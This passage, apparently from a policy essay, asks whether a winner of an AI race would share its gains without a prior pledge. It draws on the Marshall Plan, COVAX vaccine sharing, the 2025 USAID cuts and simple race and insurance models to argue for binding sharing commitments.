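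Kennan thought the money mattered less than the confidence it would create. MountainRunner's *Certain Aspects of the European Recovery Problem from the U.S. Standpoint* (2015) quotes his secret memo of July 1947, which placed much of the plan's value in its psychological and political by-products. He wanted to keep this quiet because Europeans had to believe in the economic programme for it to work. The Congressional Research Service quotes his later view that the psychological effect was "four-fifths accomplished before the first supplies arrived".

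The strongest evidence for an economic motive comes from Will Clayton, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. The State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* records him telling colleagues on 28 May 1947 that Europe was running a deficit of $5 billion a year with the dollar area, and that American coal, grain and the cost of transport were among the largest items. He said that when Europe's dollars ran out, American exports would fall and unsold goods would pile up, leading to a depression. In an interview published as *Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton* (2014), he said he believed one of his memoranda was the basis of Marshall's speech in June 1947.

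The historian Michael Hogan also emphasises trade. According to an essay on the Warbird Forum, he wrote that American planners thought a dynamic economy "required American trade and investment abroad", but gave little documentation for this claim.

Giving away exports is an expensive way to create customers. If taxpayers buy $100 of wheat from a farmer and ship it to France, the country loses $100 of wheat, unless the wheat would otherwise have gone to waste. In 1948 fewer than 4% of American workers were unemployed and prices were rising fast, so little of what the country sent would have been wasted at home. Truman appointed the President's Committee on Foreign Aid, which reported in *European Recovery and American Aid* (1947), and asked it how much the country could safely afford to send. Clayton's worry may have been reasonable as a long-term forecast, but it was a poor reason to give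 aid in 1948.

Officials also wanted a Europe with fewer trade barriers and closer political ties. Kennan's May memorandum already called for a regional association of Western European states. By early 1948, in the State Department's *Review of Current Trends*, he assumed that Western Europe would escape Communist control and asked what pattern there "would best suit our national interests". This motive could outlast the fear of Communist control. It fits Ikenberry's theory that a winner builds an order others accept, although these plans also served to contain a rival.

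Secretary of State George Marshall gave the humanitarian reason when he announced the offer at Harvard on 5 June 1947. He said American policy was directed "not against any country or doctrine but against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". Many Americans sincerely shared this concern. That November, a train organised by the columnist Drew Pearson crossed the country and collected food worth some $40 million.

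But the planners did not choose which countries to include out of compassion. At the meeting on 28 May, Dean Acheson asked how concentrating the plan on Europe would affect other regions, and two officials told him there would be "no untoward repercussions" in the Near or Far East. Asia had hundreds of millions of poorer people, but leaving them out seemed safe to these officials.

### How Congress came to vote for it

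President Truman, a Democrat, had to get the plan through a Republican Congress in an election year. Many Americans wanted tax cuts. Opponents called the plan "a socialist blueprint" and calculated that it would cost every American $129. In early autumn 1947, only half the public had heard of it, and many of those were against it.

The government responded by campaigning for the plan. Cabinet members toured the country, and a citizens' committee under Henry Stimson, who had favoured sharing atomic information in 1945, circulated petitions and lobbied Congress. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, helped write the law. More than 200 members of Congress had visited Europe by that autumn. By December two-thirds of the public had heard of the plan and only 17% opposed it.

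In Congress, supporters used almost every argument, including peace, charity and exports, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration found the Communist threat the most compelling. In January 1948 the State Department published German documents about the 1939 pact between Hitler and Stalin. In February Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and on 10 March its foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, was found dead below his window. The Senate approved the plan three days later by 69 votes to 17, and the House approved it on 31 March by 329 to 74.

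The coup can't explain the change in public opinion, which came first, but it probably made the majorities larger and the votes quicker. Even so, Truman asked for $6.8 billion for the first 15 months, and Congress authorised only $5.3 billion for one year. Congress also insisted on voting again every year, so even this winner never firmly promised four years of aid.

### The conditions

European governments had to prepare a joint recovery programme before receiving Marshall aid. The State Department accepted the programme only after they promised to meet production targets, stabilise their currencies and cut trade barriers. The United States pressed them on trade throughout. The European governments had removed half of their import quotas by the end of 1949 and three-quarters by February 1951.

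Counterpart funds gave the United States some influence over how recipient governments spent their own money. When a French mill bought American wheat under the plan, Washington paid the supplier in dollars and the mill paid in francs. The francs went into a fund, which the French government could spend on power stations or railways if American officials approved. Each dollar of aid bought wheat and provided a dollar's worth of francs for investment.

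American leverage varied a good deal. Britain mostly used its counterpart fund to pay off government debt, which gave Washington little say. In April 1950 the United States withheld aid from Greece to force policy changes, and it threatened to do the same to Italy. The United States could use 5% of the counterpart funds for its own running costs and for raw materials it wanted, and it paid for bauxite projects in Jamaica, then a British colony.

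Congress also looked after American business. Half of the goods had to travel on American ships, a quarter of the wheat had to be shipped as flour to give American mills the work, and surplus farm goods had to come from the United States. About 70% of what Europeans bought with the plan's dollars was American. These rules were a small burden on Europe compared with the $12 billion it received in gifts, and the administration angered some American firms by telling Europeans to buy from each other first.

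### The offer to the Soviet bloc

Marshall didn't exclude the Soviet Union. Kennan wanted to keep the plan open to Czechoslovakia and other countries in the Soviet sphere if they guaranteed to take part constructively. But officials meeting on 28 May agreed that Eastern European countries could join only if they gave up the "near-exclusive Soviet orientation of their economies". According to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, Kennan and others hoped the plan would help pry the Eastern countries away from Moscow.

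Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, left the Paris talks on 2 July 1947. His government said that disclosing its economic plans would infringe its sovereignty and that the Americans only wanted to increase their exports. Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to the next conference but withdrew after Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow.

As with the Baruch Plan, the United States had made the Soviet Union an offer it was likely to refuse, so it is uncertain how much the Americans would have paid if the Soviets had accepted. Congress would probably have voted for much less if some of the money had been going to Stalin.

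The plan may also have harmed the people it left out. Kennan's staff predicted in 1947 that the halt to Communist gains in the West would force Moscow to tighten its hold on the East, and the Czech coup came a few months later.

### Did the money rebuild Europe?

By the end of 1951, industrial production in the participating countries was 55% higher than in 1947. How much of this growth came from American aid is disputed. According to Crafts (2011), early accounts treated the plan as a massive success, until the economic historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the aid had little direct effect on growth and that the Americans could not rebuild Europe to their own design. In many countries, industrial production had already returned to its prewar level by 1947.

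J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen replied in 1993 that the plan mattered mainly because of the policies it encouraged. They agreed that the aid was too small to have transformed investment. But it let governments balance budgets and free prices without cutting living standards as sharply, and American conditions pushed them towards open markets. Hogan also gives the plan more credit than Milward does. In his 2018 history, Benn Steil pays more attention to security and argues that recovery also depended on the American military guarantee that followed in 1949.

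The aid had uneven political effects. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that Communist strength in Western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951. But the French Communist Party won about 26% of the vote in 1951, after France had received more aid than any country except Britain.

If Milward is right, the United States paid more than the recipients needed. A winner decides what to share based on what it believes at the time, and in 1947 Clayton believed that Europe was close to collapse. An AI winner that underestimated the harm to other countries could share too little.

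### The same winner when it was less afraid

During the war, the United States supplied its allies with about $50 billion of weapons, food and other goods through the Lend-Lease programme, mostly without asking for repayment. Truman ended the programme on 21 August 1945, a week after Japan surrendered, and gave Britain almost no warning. Congress had already barred the use of Lend-Lease for postwar reconstruction, so he had little legal room to continue it. The final settlement was generous: Britain had to pay only $650 million, mainly for goods and equipment it kept.

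Britain then asked for new money. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led its negotiators, hoped for a gift, but in December 1945 he had to accept a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest. Britain would repay it in 50 yearly instalments of about $119 million, starting in 1951. Discounted at 2.5%, the rate on the American government's own long-term war bonds, the instalments together were worth about $3 billion in 1946. So roughly a fifth of the loan was a gift, and the rest was ordinary lending.

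The loan came with the harsh condition that Britain let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned for dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. Britain began allowing this on 15 July 1947, but lost dollars so quickly that it stopped the exchanges after five weeks. Congress had approved the loan by only 46 votes to 34 in the Senate and 219 to 155 in the House, even though relations with the Soviet Union were already getting worse and some supporters cited this as a reason to approve it. Two years after that vote, the Marshall Plan gave Britain nearly as much money, most of which it never had to repay.

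Total aid to Europe did not rise under the Marshall Plan. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States provided about $11 billion between July 1945 and December 1947, slightly more per year than under the plan, but two-thirds of this was loans.

| Period | Main danger as American officials saw it | Gifts as a share of American output |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 to 1945 | Germany and Japan | About 5% |
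| Mid-1945 to 1947 | Growing friction with the Soviet Union | About 0.6%, and twice as much in loans |
| 1948 to 1951 | Communist gains in Western Europe | About 1%, and a little in loans |

The United States gave most when it was most afraid, but the difference between the two postwar periods is smaller than the Marshall Plan's reputation suggests. Fear was one reason for the change. Another was that by 1947 Europe couldn't repay more loans, and Kennan warned against talking of loans where there was no plausible prospect of repayment. That left a choice between gifts and no aid, and fear helps explain why Congress chose gifts.

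Officials knew the security argument before they were willing to pay for it. In July 1945, a War Department draft memorandum for Truman, now in the State Department's published records, described an economically stable Europe as one of the greatest assurances of security and peace. Even so, the United States ended Lend-Lease a month later.

Some of the early gifts are good evidence of humanitarian feeling. The United States paid for about $2.7 billion of the relief that UNRRA, a United Nations agency, distributed after the war. Poland, Yugoslavia and Soviet Ukraine were among the recipients, so the money was not just for allies. But American support ended in 1947, partly because members of Congress disliked helping Communist governments.

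### What the Soviet Union took

The Soviet Union, which had also won the war, took resources from the territory it held. It removed factories, railway track and goods from its zone of Germany and claimed part of what the remaining plants produced. Estimates of what it took from eastern Germany alone range from about $10 billion to $14 billion, depending on the prices used. The economist Paul Marer estimated that about $14 billion flowed to the Soviet Union from Eastern Europe in the decade after the war, close to the amount the United States sent to Western Europe through the Marshall Plan. Even the lowest estimate for eastern Germany comes to more than $500 per East German, while the Marshall Plan provided about $28 per West German.

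The two winners were in very different positions, so values alone may not explain this contrast. American output had grown by more than half during the war. The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people and much of its industry, mostly to a German invasion, and it saw reparations as compensation. In January 1945 Molotov asked the United States for a $6 billion loan but never got it.

The Americans also treated Germans harshly at first. Their 1945 occupation orders forbade rebuilding the German economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. American and British teams carried off German patents and industrial secrets, which the historian John Gimbel thought might have been worth close to $10 billion. The US government replaced the orders in July 1947, a month after Marshall's speech. By then the Americans needed German coal and support, though Germans were no more deserving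 than in 1945.

Soviet policy changed in a similar way. In June 1953 workers across East Germany went on strike and demonstrated until Soviet tanks stopped them. In August the Soviet government cancelled all reparations from the start of 1954, returned 33 companies it had taken over and offered a loan. The Soviet Union was also richer by then, but the timing suggests it was trying to prevent another uprising.

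### A winner with no rival

The Europeans who received Marshall aid could not have attacked the United States, but they had leverage because they might vote Communist or turn to Moscow. Countries that can choose between American and Chinese AI have similar leverage, and they would lose it if one side won so completely that the other had nothing to offer. A condition like Kennan's, that Washington could stop the aid at once, would then be more powerful because the recipients would have no other source of help.

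Such a winner would also find it harder to justify aid at home. Truman's officials found that the Communist threat persuaded Congress better than any other argument. Without it, they would have had to rely on compassion and trade. Compassion might still have persuaded Congress to fund something like the relief of 1945 to 1947, though that effort was already ending when the Marshall Plan began. Trade would be a weaker argument for an AI winner than it was for Clayton, because a country that can always find more work for its AI at home needs foreign customers less.

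The plan was also easier to support because it had an end date. Kennan wanted it to run for four or five years, after which Western Europe would "no longer need to be the object of charity from outside". That was realistic because Europe already had skilled workers and mostly needed capital. If advanced AI permanently made the work of people in poorer countries worth much less, they would need support for decades, and no president could tell Congress when the payments would stop.

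## Do voluntary gifts arrive in time and last? Vaccines, foreign aid and access to AI models

A voluntary gift made after a win can be as large as a promised share but worth less to its recipients, because it may come too late or stop without warning. The Marshall Plan mostly avoided both problems, even though Congress had to vote on it every year. Covid-19 vaccines and the aid cuts of 2025 are less encouraging examples. AI companies already give away some access to their models, but they have begun to limit the strongest ones to selected users.

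### Insurance that rich countries could buy elsewhere

In April 2020, before anyone had a Covid-19 vaccine, the World Health Organization (WHO), the research fund CEPI, and Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, set up COVAX to try to settle who would get the doses. In *COVAX explained* (2020), Berkley, then Gavi's chief executive, wrote that countries would pool their orders for many experimental vaccines and divide up whichever ones worked. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and aid would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. Every country would receive doses at the same rate relative to its population, and no country would get enough for more than 20% of its people until all the others had been offered that much. COVAX aimed to have 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

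Berkley called the scheme an insurance policy for rich countries. More than 170 vaccines were in development, and he put the chance of success at about 20% for those that had reached clinical trials, so a government that had ordered only one would probably end up without a working vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same insurance argument for agreeing to share before an AI race is decided.

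But a rich government could insure itself against failure by ordering several vaccines. If each had an independent 20% chance of working, ordering nine gave an 87% chance that at least one would work. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 of these advance purchase agreements, including nine each for the United States and Britain and eight for Canada. High-income countries have 14% of the world's people but reserved more than half of the doses, according to an analysis cited in *A new definition for global bioethics*.

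*What vaccine inequity has taught us* points out that COVAX put no limits on these private deals. Its richer members signed binding agreements to pay for the doses they ordered through it, but they could still get ahead of it in the queue. COVAX also raised money slowly. By September 2020 it had about $700 million of the $2 billion it wanted that year for poorer countries. A sharing pledge for AI could also fail to limit private deals. A state could sign a modest pledge and then reserve most of the leading companies' computing power for itself, leaving little to share.

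### Two billion doses

| When | COVAX doses for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Target, September 2020 | 2 billion |
| Forecast, June 2021 | about 1.9 billion |
| Forecast, September 2021 | about 1.4 billion |
| Delivered by the end of the year | 910 million |

The two forecasts come from Paton (2021), *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*, and the final figure comes from de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022), *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*. In WHO's *COVAX Joint Statement* of May 2021, the organisations behind COVAX still described the original objectives as "well within reach", provided that governments quickly found more doses and money.

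India's halt on vaccine exports was one large cause of the shortfall. COVAX had expected to get most of its AstraZeneca doses from the Serum Institute of India, but the Indian government stopped almost all vaccine exports from April 2021 because of a severe wave of infections. Gavi (2023) estimates that vaccination prevented 3.6 million deaths in India that year, so the diverted doses did a lot of good there. But African countries received only 18.2 million of the 66 million COVAX doses they had expected in the first half of 2021, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

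The United States also put its own people first, and had less excuse. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng report that it used emergency powers to make manufacturers serve the American government before other customers, so almost no doses left the country in early 2021. It even stockpiled the AstraZeneca vaccine, which its regulator never approved.

Gavi's own account is more favourable. Of the 2 billion doses, 950 million were for poorer countries, and COVAX delivered 830 million of these by the end of 2021 and the rest by mid-January. Most of the missing doses were therefore ones for richer members, many of which had other suppliers. COVAX also provided 82% of all the doses that low-income countries received that year. But those countries received very few. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, give the share of people who were fully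 vaccinated on 8 December 2021, a year after the first public vaccination:

| Income group | Fully vaccinated |
|---|---|
| High | 68.8% |
| Upper-middle (without China) | 50.1% |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% |
| Low | 3.6% |

Supply doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the poorest countries also lacked vaccinators, cold storage and the money to run a campaign, and some people refused the vaccine. But health ministries could hardly hire staff for a campaign without knowing when the doses would arrive.

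### Surplus doses

Once rich countries saw that they had ordered too many doses, COVAX asked them to donate the spare ones. Donations made up 543 million of the 910 million doses COVAX delivered in 2021, more than its own contracts supplied, which suggests that a promise doesn't always deliver more than a gift. But the contracts supplied so little partly because the donors had bought up the early supply, and COVAX might otherwise have bought some of the doses they later donated.

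The vaccine donations came late. France sent the first, 105,600 doses, in April 2021. According to de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, large donations began only in the second half of the year, when donors had largely met their own adults' demand for two doses. More than half of the year's donations to COVAX arrived in its last six weeks. By then the United States had delivered 43% of what it had pledged, France 37%, Canada 31% and Britain 22%. Only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered all they pledged.

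Many donated doses were also close to expiry, and the head of the WHO said that two-thirds had less than three months left. In November 2021 African health bodies and COVAX complained in WHO's *Joint Statement on Dose Donations of COVID-19 Vaccines to African Countries* (2021) that most donations had come at short notice. They asked for at least ten weeks of shelf life on arrival, four weeks' warning, and syringes, which most donors had not included. A country that can vaccinate 75,000 people a week and receives a million doses with eight weeks left can use 600,000 and must throw away the other 400,000.

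Some donors were slow to share vaccines because of contracts they had signed to secure their own supply. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng cite leaked agreements in which the US government promised four manufacturers not to use their doses abroad. The companies also worried about who would be liable for side effects, and the European Union took six months or longer to agree terms with some of them. An AI winner that decided to share might face similar obstacles if it had already sold exclusive rights to its best systems.

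Donors also chose who got the doses, although COVAX had asked them not to. Portugal sent 36% of its donations directly to former colonies, and China, India and Russia bypassed COVAX altogether. Until mid-November, every dose Spain gave through COVAX went to Latin America. A report in the Lancet, based on Gavi's figures, found that donors had restricted who could receive 75% of the doses they had given COVAX by October.

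### The price of a few months

Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, modelled what would have happened in 20 poorer countries if their vaccinations had started on the same day as America's. Each country got the same number of doses as in reality, but one to four months sooner. The earlier start would have prevented between 6% and 50% of COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021, depending on the country. Morocco, which had plenty of doses, would have gained most, while Angola and Zambia had so few that starting earlier would have helped much less. If the 20 countries had also vaccinated at the American rate, they would have prevented between 54% and 94% of their deaths.

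These figures are rough because they come from a model that assumes people would have behaved the same way with more vaccine. Watson and colleagues also found a large loss using a different model. They estimate that if each low-income country had reached COVAX's 20% target, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries, which works out to about 80,000.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* finds that sharing vaccines earlier could have cut deaths in poorer countries substantially while raising them only slightly in some rich ones, as long as the rich countries still vaccinated their most vulnerable people promptly and kept restrictions for longer. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to share, since infections abroad could produce new variants that endangered them too. They still did not share until they had finished vaccinating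 at home.

A much richer winner might do better than the vaccine donors did. In early 2021, every vaccine dose sent abroad left one fewer for people at home, whereas another copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to make. But the chips that run the model are scarce, so the vaccine case is a better guide to how a winner would share computing power than to how it would share money.

The gap eventually narrowed, but too late for people who died waiting for vaccines in 2021. When COVAX closed in December 2023, Gavi (2023) reported that 57% of people in its poorer member countries had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide.

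### How fast a donor can stop

Foreign aid has a different weakness, which is that a new government can quickly cut it. The United States had run its aid agency, USAID, since 1961, and in 2024 it was the world's largest donor by far. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days. By March his government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. The agency closed on 1 July, and the State Department took over what remained.

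Congress had voted for much of this money, but the administration withheld some of it. In September, the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep back about $4 billion, days before the authority to spend it ran out. Even a gift written into a budget law depended on the president's willingness to give it.

A 2015 British law requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on aid every year. But if ministers miss it, they only have to explain why to Parliament, and no court can enforce the target. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, during the pandemic, and in February 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Germany and France, two other large donors, also reduced their aid budgets.

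Aid from rich countries fell by about 7% in 2024. According to preliminary figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks aid, it fell by another 23% in 2025, after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, to about $174 billion. This was the largest one-year fall on record, and the United States accounted for about three-quarters of it.

Estimates of the harm from the USAID cuts vary widely. In the largest well-known one, published in the Lancet in 2025, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues compared death rates across 133 countries that had received different amounts of USAID money. They concluded that the agency's work had prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, and projected around 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (roughly 8 to 20 million) if the cuts last. Countries that received more aid may differ from the others in ways their statistics didn't catch,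 and the projection assumes that nobody replaces the lost funding. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, multiplied the money lost from each kind of programme by the lives it usually saves per dollar. They estimated between half a million and a million deaths in 2025. Their estimate is probably the better guide to what has happened so far, because it starts from the money that actually stopped.

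A gift that stops suddenly can also do more damage than one that never came. Clinics that relied on American HIV drugs often had not built up another supply, and patients who stop treatment become ill and infectious again. Even the possibility of a stop makes a gift less useful. Suppose a donor offers to pay for a country's hospitals, and there is a 10% chance each year that it will pull out. There is only a 48% chance that it will still be paying in seven years, when a student who starts medical school today qualifies. A cautious health minister would spend the money on things that bring quick benefits, such as bed nets, and train fewer doctors. She might reasonably prefer a smaller sum that she could count on.

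The United States could easily afford the aid it cut, which was a tiny part of its budget at a time when the country was richer than ever. A winner ten times richer could stop giving just as easily if its leaders came to dislike the recipients or thought that voters did. Such a winner would find Britain's choice between aid and defence easier, unless it still faced a serious rival. Still, voluntary giving can last a very long time. American aid continued for more than 60 years under presidents of both parties and probably saved tens of millions of lives, but recipients couldn't have known in 2024 that it was about to end.

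### What AI companies already spread

AI companies already give away a lot of access to their models, mostly because they benefit from doing so. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying. The next month it offered users in India a free year of one of its paid plans. Paid access has also become cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index calculated that the cost of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

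Little of this is sharing under the definition used here. A free year in India is a way to win customers in a huge market, and OpenAI began testing adverts on free users in the United States in early 2026. People still benefit, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that growing populations and rising incomes will make poorer countries more attractive markets over time. They add that software spreads more easily than physical technology. But this spread depends on competition and on customers who are worth winning. A company with no rivals could raise its prices or end its free service. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also notes that two billion people have no internet connection, so free access does not help them.

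Open-weight models are more durable gifts than aid programmes, because their developers publish the files needed to run them and anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. If DeepSeek stopped sharing its models, a hospital in Kenya that had downloaded R1 could go on using it, whereas a hospital that relied on an American aid programme would lose that support if the US government ended it. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish its next model, and R1 would gradually become outdated.

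Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a similar gift from Volvo. In 1959 one of its engineers, Nils Bohlin, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the patent without paying, though nobody had made it promise to. The belt spread quickly and has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, did the opposite with the forceps they invented in the early 1600s to help with difficult births. To protect their business, they hid them from everyone outside the family for more than three generations. Other doctors got forceps only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, showed his own version in 1723.

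Sharing would have cost Volvo and the Chamberlens almost nothing, so abundance can't explain why only Volvo shared its invention. Volvo had many competitors and could hope to gain a reputation for safety, while the Chamberlens had no competition. AI developers seem to follow a similar pattern, since the companies that publish their models are usually trying to catch up. The strongest models are almost all closed, and a developer that moves into the lead gives up more by publishing.

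### When danger is the reason to withhold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic said it had found thousands that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could have used such flaws to break into computers. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. OpenAI had its own programme, which gave vetted security specialists a less restricted model. By the autumn, developers commonly gave the public a version that refuses dangerous requests and kept the full abilities for a small group.

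Governments restrict access as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let about 18 close allies buy unlimited numbers of advanced American AI chips, limited sales to most other countries, and barred sales to rivals such as China. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before most of it took effect, but has kept many other controls on sales to China.

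The safety argument for limiting access to strong AI models is serious. Suppose access to a model is worth $200 a year to each of 10 million people, or $2 billion in all. If one user in a million wants to do serious harm, there are ten such users. If each has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. That exceeds the benefit, so even a winner that cared about everyone equally would refuse access. With vaccines, by contrast, each person who received one made others a little safer.

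Money does not have this problem. If the winner paid the same $2 billion to the 10 million people in cash, the ten dangerous ones would get $200 each, which would hardly help them attack anyone. A large grant could still arm a hostile government, but the winner could pay households and clinics directly. A model's danger is therefore a good reason to withhold it but a poor reason to keep the profits from it. Withholding the model even strengthens the case for paying, since the people who are shut out lose something for everyone else's safety. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines limits on the spread of dangerous abilities with redistribution of the economic gains.

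A winner can also share what a dangerous model produces. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a free web browser and the browser's makers fix it, the fix protects users in Lagos as much as users in San Francisco. The winner could likewise publish the recipe for a drug and keep back the model that designed it. Outsiders would still depend on the winner to choose which drugs to look for.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous, because exclusive access is profitable, or both. The first partners in Anthropic's programme were mostly large American companies. One sign of a company's motive would be whether it gave anything to the people it excluded. No developer that has restricted a model on security grounds is publicly known to have offered money to the countries left out.

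## Can motives after the win replace a promise made before it?

A sharing pledge that the winner kept would do four things:

- It would distribute some of the winner's gains to other people.
- It would insure the competitors, who don't know in advance which of them will lose.
- It would calm the race, because winning would bring less and losing would cost less.
- It would give outsiders a claim that they could press if the winner refused to pay.

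A winner that never signed a pledge may still share its gains out of goodwill, out of fear, or because voters insist. Without a pledge, though, it is harder to insure the losers or calm the race, because both depend on what competitors believe while they are still racing. A pledge would also give the losers a claim, which matters most if the winner doesn't want to pay.

### Distributing the gains

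On average, winners that signed no pledge might give away more than the Windfall Clause would collect. Suppose one winner in ten is like the founder who keeps $50 billion a year and gives away the rest, and the other nine give away 1%. From a $2 trillion profit, the generous winner would give $1.95 trillion and each of the others $20 billion. The average would be $213 billion, compared with $174.62 billion under the Clause. But in nine cases out of ten, recipients would get only about a ninth of what they would have received under the Clause.

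A gift is more likely if many people own the winner, because only one of them has to be generous. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) imagines AI making people rich enough to own whole galaxies. If one "slightly generous" person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. He thinks at least one of the large investors in today's AI companies is probably that generous. If each of 20 large owners had an independent 10% chance of being generous, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was.

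The argument holds only if the gains are that enormous. An owner who received a twentieth of a $2 trillion profit and gave away 0.1% of that share would provide $100 million, or about one cent for each person in the world.

### Insuring the loser

An example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much a guarantee can be worth. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning the race. The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls 10,000 units, while the loser keeps 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 units each.

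Both countries have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. If 1 unit scores 0, then 10 units score 1, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4. Racing gives each country an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, for an average of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the race, and the deal offers 5,000.

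The next figures extend the example and are not Forethought's. Suppose there is no deal, but both countries know that the winner will keep 9,900 units and leave the loser with 100. The race is then worth about 995 units to each country, ten times as much as before. The winner gives up only 1% of its gains, but the gift makes the loser a hundred times richer. If there is only a 50% chance of this gift, the race is worth about 315 units.

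The table also gives the results if satisfaction rises with the square root of resources, and if every unit matters equally (linear utility).

| What the winner does | Value of racing, logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100 | 2,550 | 5,000 |
| Has a 10% chance of giving the loser half | 148 | 2,758 | 5,000 |
| Has a 50% chance of leaving the loser 100 units | 315 | 2,769 | 5,000 |
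| Always leaves the loser 100 units | 995 | 2,997 | 5,000 |
| Always gives the loser half, as under the deal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A 10% chance of receiving half of 10,000 units is worth 500 units on average, five times as much as a certain 100 units. But it is worth much less as insurance, because the loser gets nothing nine times out of ten. Competitors who want insurance should therefore prefer a small promise they can rely on to a large gift they may never receive.

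A country with linear utility has no use for insurance. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and reasonably well off is probably closer to the logarithmic column. A government that wants the largest possible lead over its rivals, or a founder whose project can always use more money, is closer to the linear column.

Equal shares would also divide power. If each country had 5,000 units, neither could easily dominate the other, whereas a loser living on a gift of 100 couldn't stop the winner from taking it back. Forethought adds that people in a world with two systems could compare them and move between them, which a single ruler could prevent.

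The opportunity for such a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. At even odds, each country needs only 100 units to match the value of racing, which leaves 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, to bargain over. Forethought calculates that this surplus falls to 60% if the United States has a 90% chance of winning, to 37% at 95% and to 9% at 99%. At 99%, the United States would insist on at least 91% of the total. A country that waits to see whether the leader is generous therefore gives up most of what it could have bargained for.

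A deal like this would insure only countries with some chance of winning. Nigeria, for example, has little chance, so the United States and China would not need to offer it anything. The distributor under a Windfall Clause could pay people in any country, but those people would depend on the generosity of whoever wrote the contract.

### Calming the race

Economists often model races as all-pay contests, in which every competitor pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. In a simple version, a company's chance of winning is:

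a × its own spending / (b + everyone's spending)

Here a is the best chance of winning that a company's technology allows, and b measures how hard the problem is. Suppose a is 50%, b is $100 billion and the prize is $1 trillion. A company that maximizes its chance of winning without losing money on average will spend $400 billion for a 40% chance. Rivals with slightly worse technology stay out, because they couldn't expect to break even against so much spending.

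The company would spend only $300 billion if it knew it would have to give away a fifth of the prize, and $375 billion if it thought there was a one-in-four chance of having to. Its spending depends on the cost it expects when it decides how hard to race, so a gift that nobody foresees does not change how much it spends.

A generous founder may not slow down. If she looks forward to giving a fifth of the prize to her favourite causes, she will still spend the full $400 billion, because that fifth is part of what she hopes to win. Her rivals also have little reason to slow down unless they care about the same causes. A pledge to pay a common distributor slows the race more, because every competitor could expect money to go to causes it values, whoever won.

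Sharing can even make a race more intense. Suppose a company that built a strong but not dominant system could collect a second prize of $200 billion, and its best chance of doing so was also 50%. It would then spend $500 billion, because failure would cost it less. A selfish winner's payments to dangerous rivals can have the same effect, but a pledge that pays people whether or not they joined the race doesn't.

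Competitors also choose how careful to be, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a Windfall Clause to an earlier model of this choice. Each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a safe win to the loser depends on "enmity", which measures how much a company minds a rival winning. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth half as much to the loser as its own would have been.

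Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's and enmity is 0.5. The leader will choose only 40% safety. The rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 20%, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, half of 40%, so the rival has no reason to cut its safety. If the leader were any safer, the rival would do better by overtaking it.

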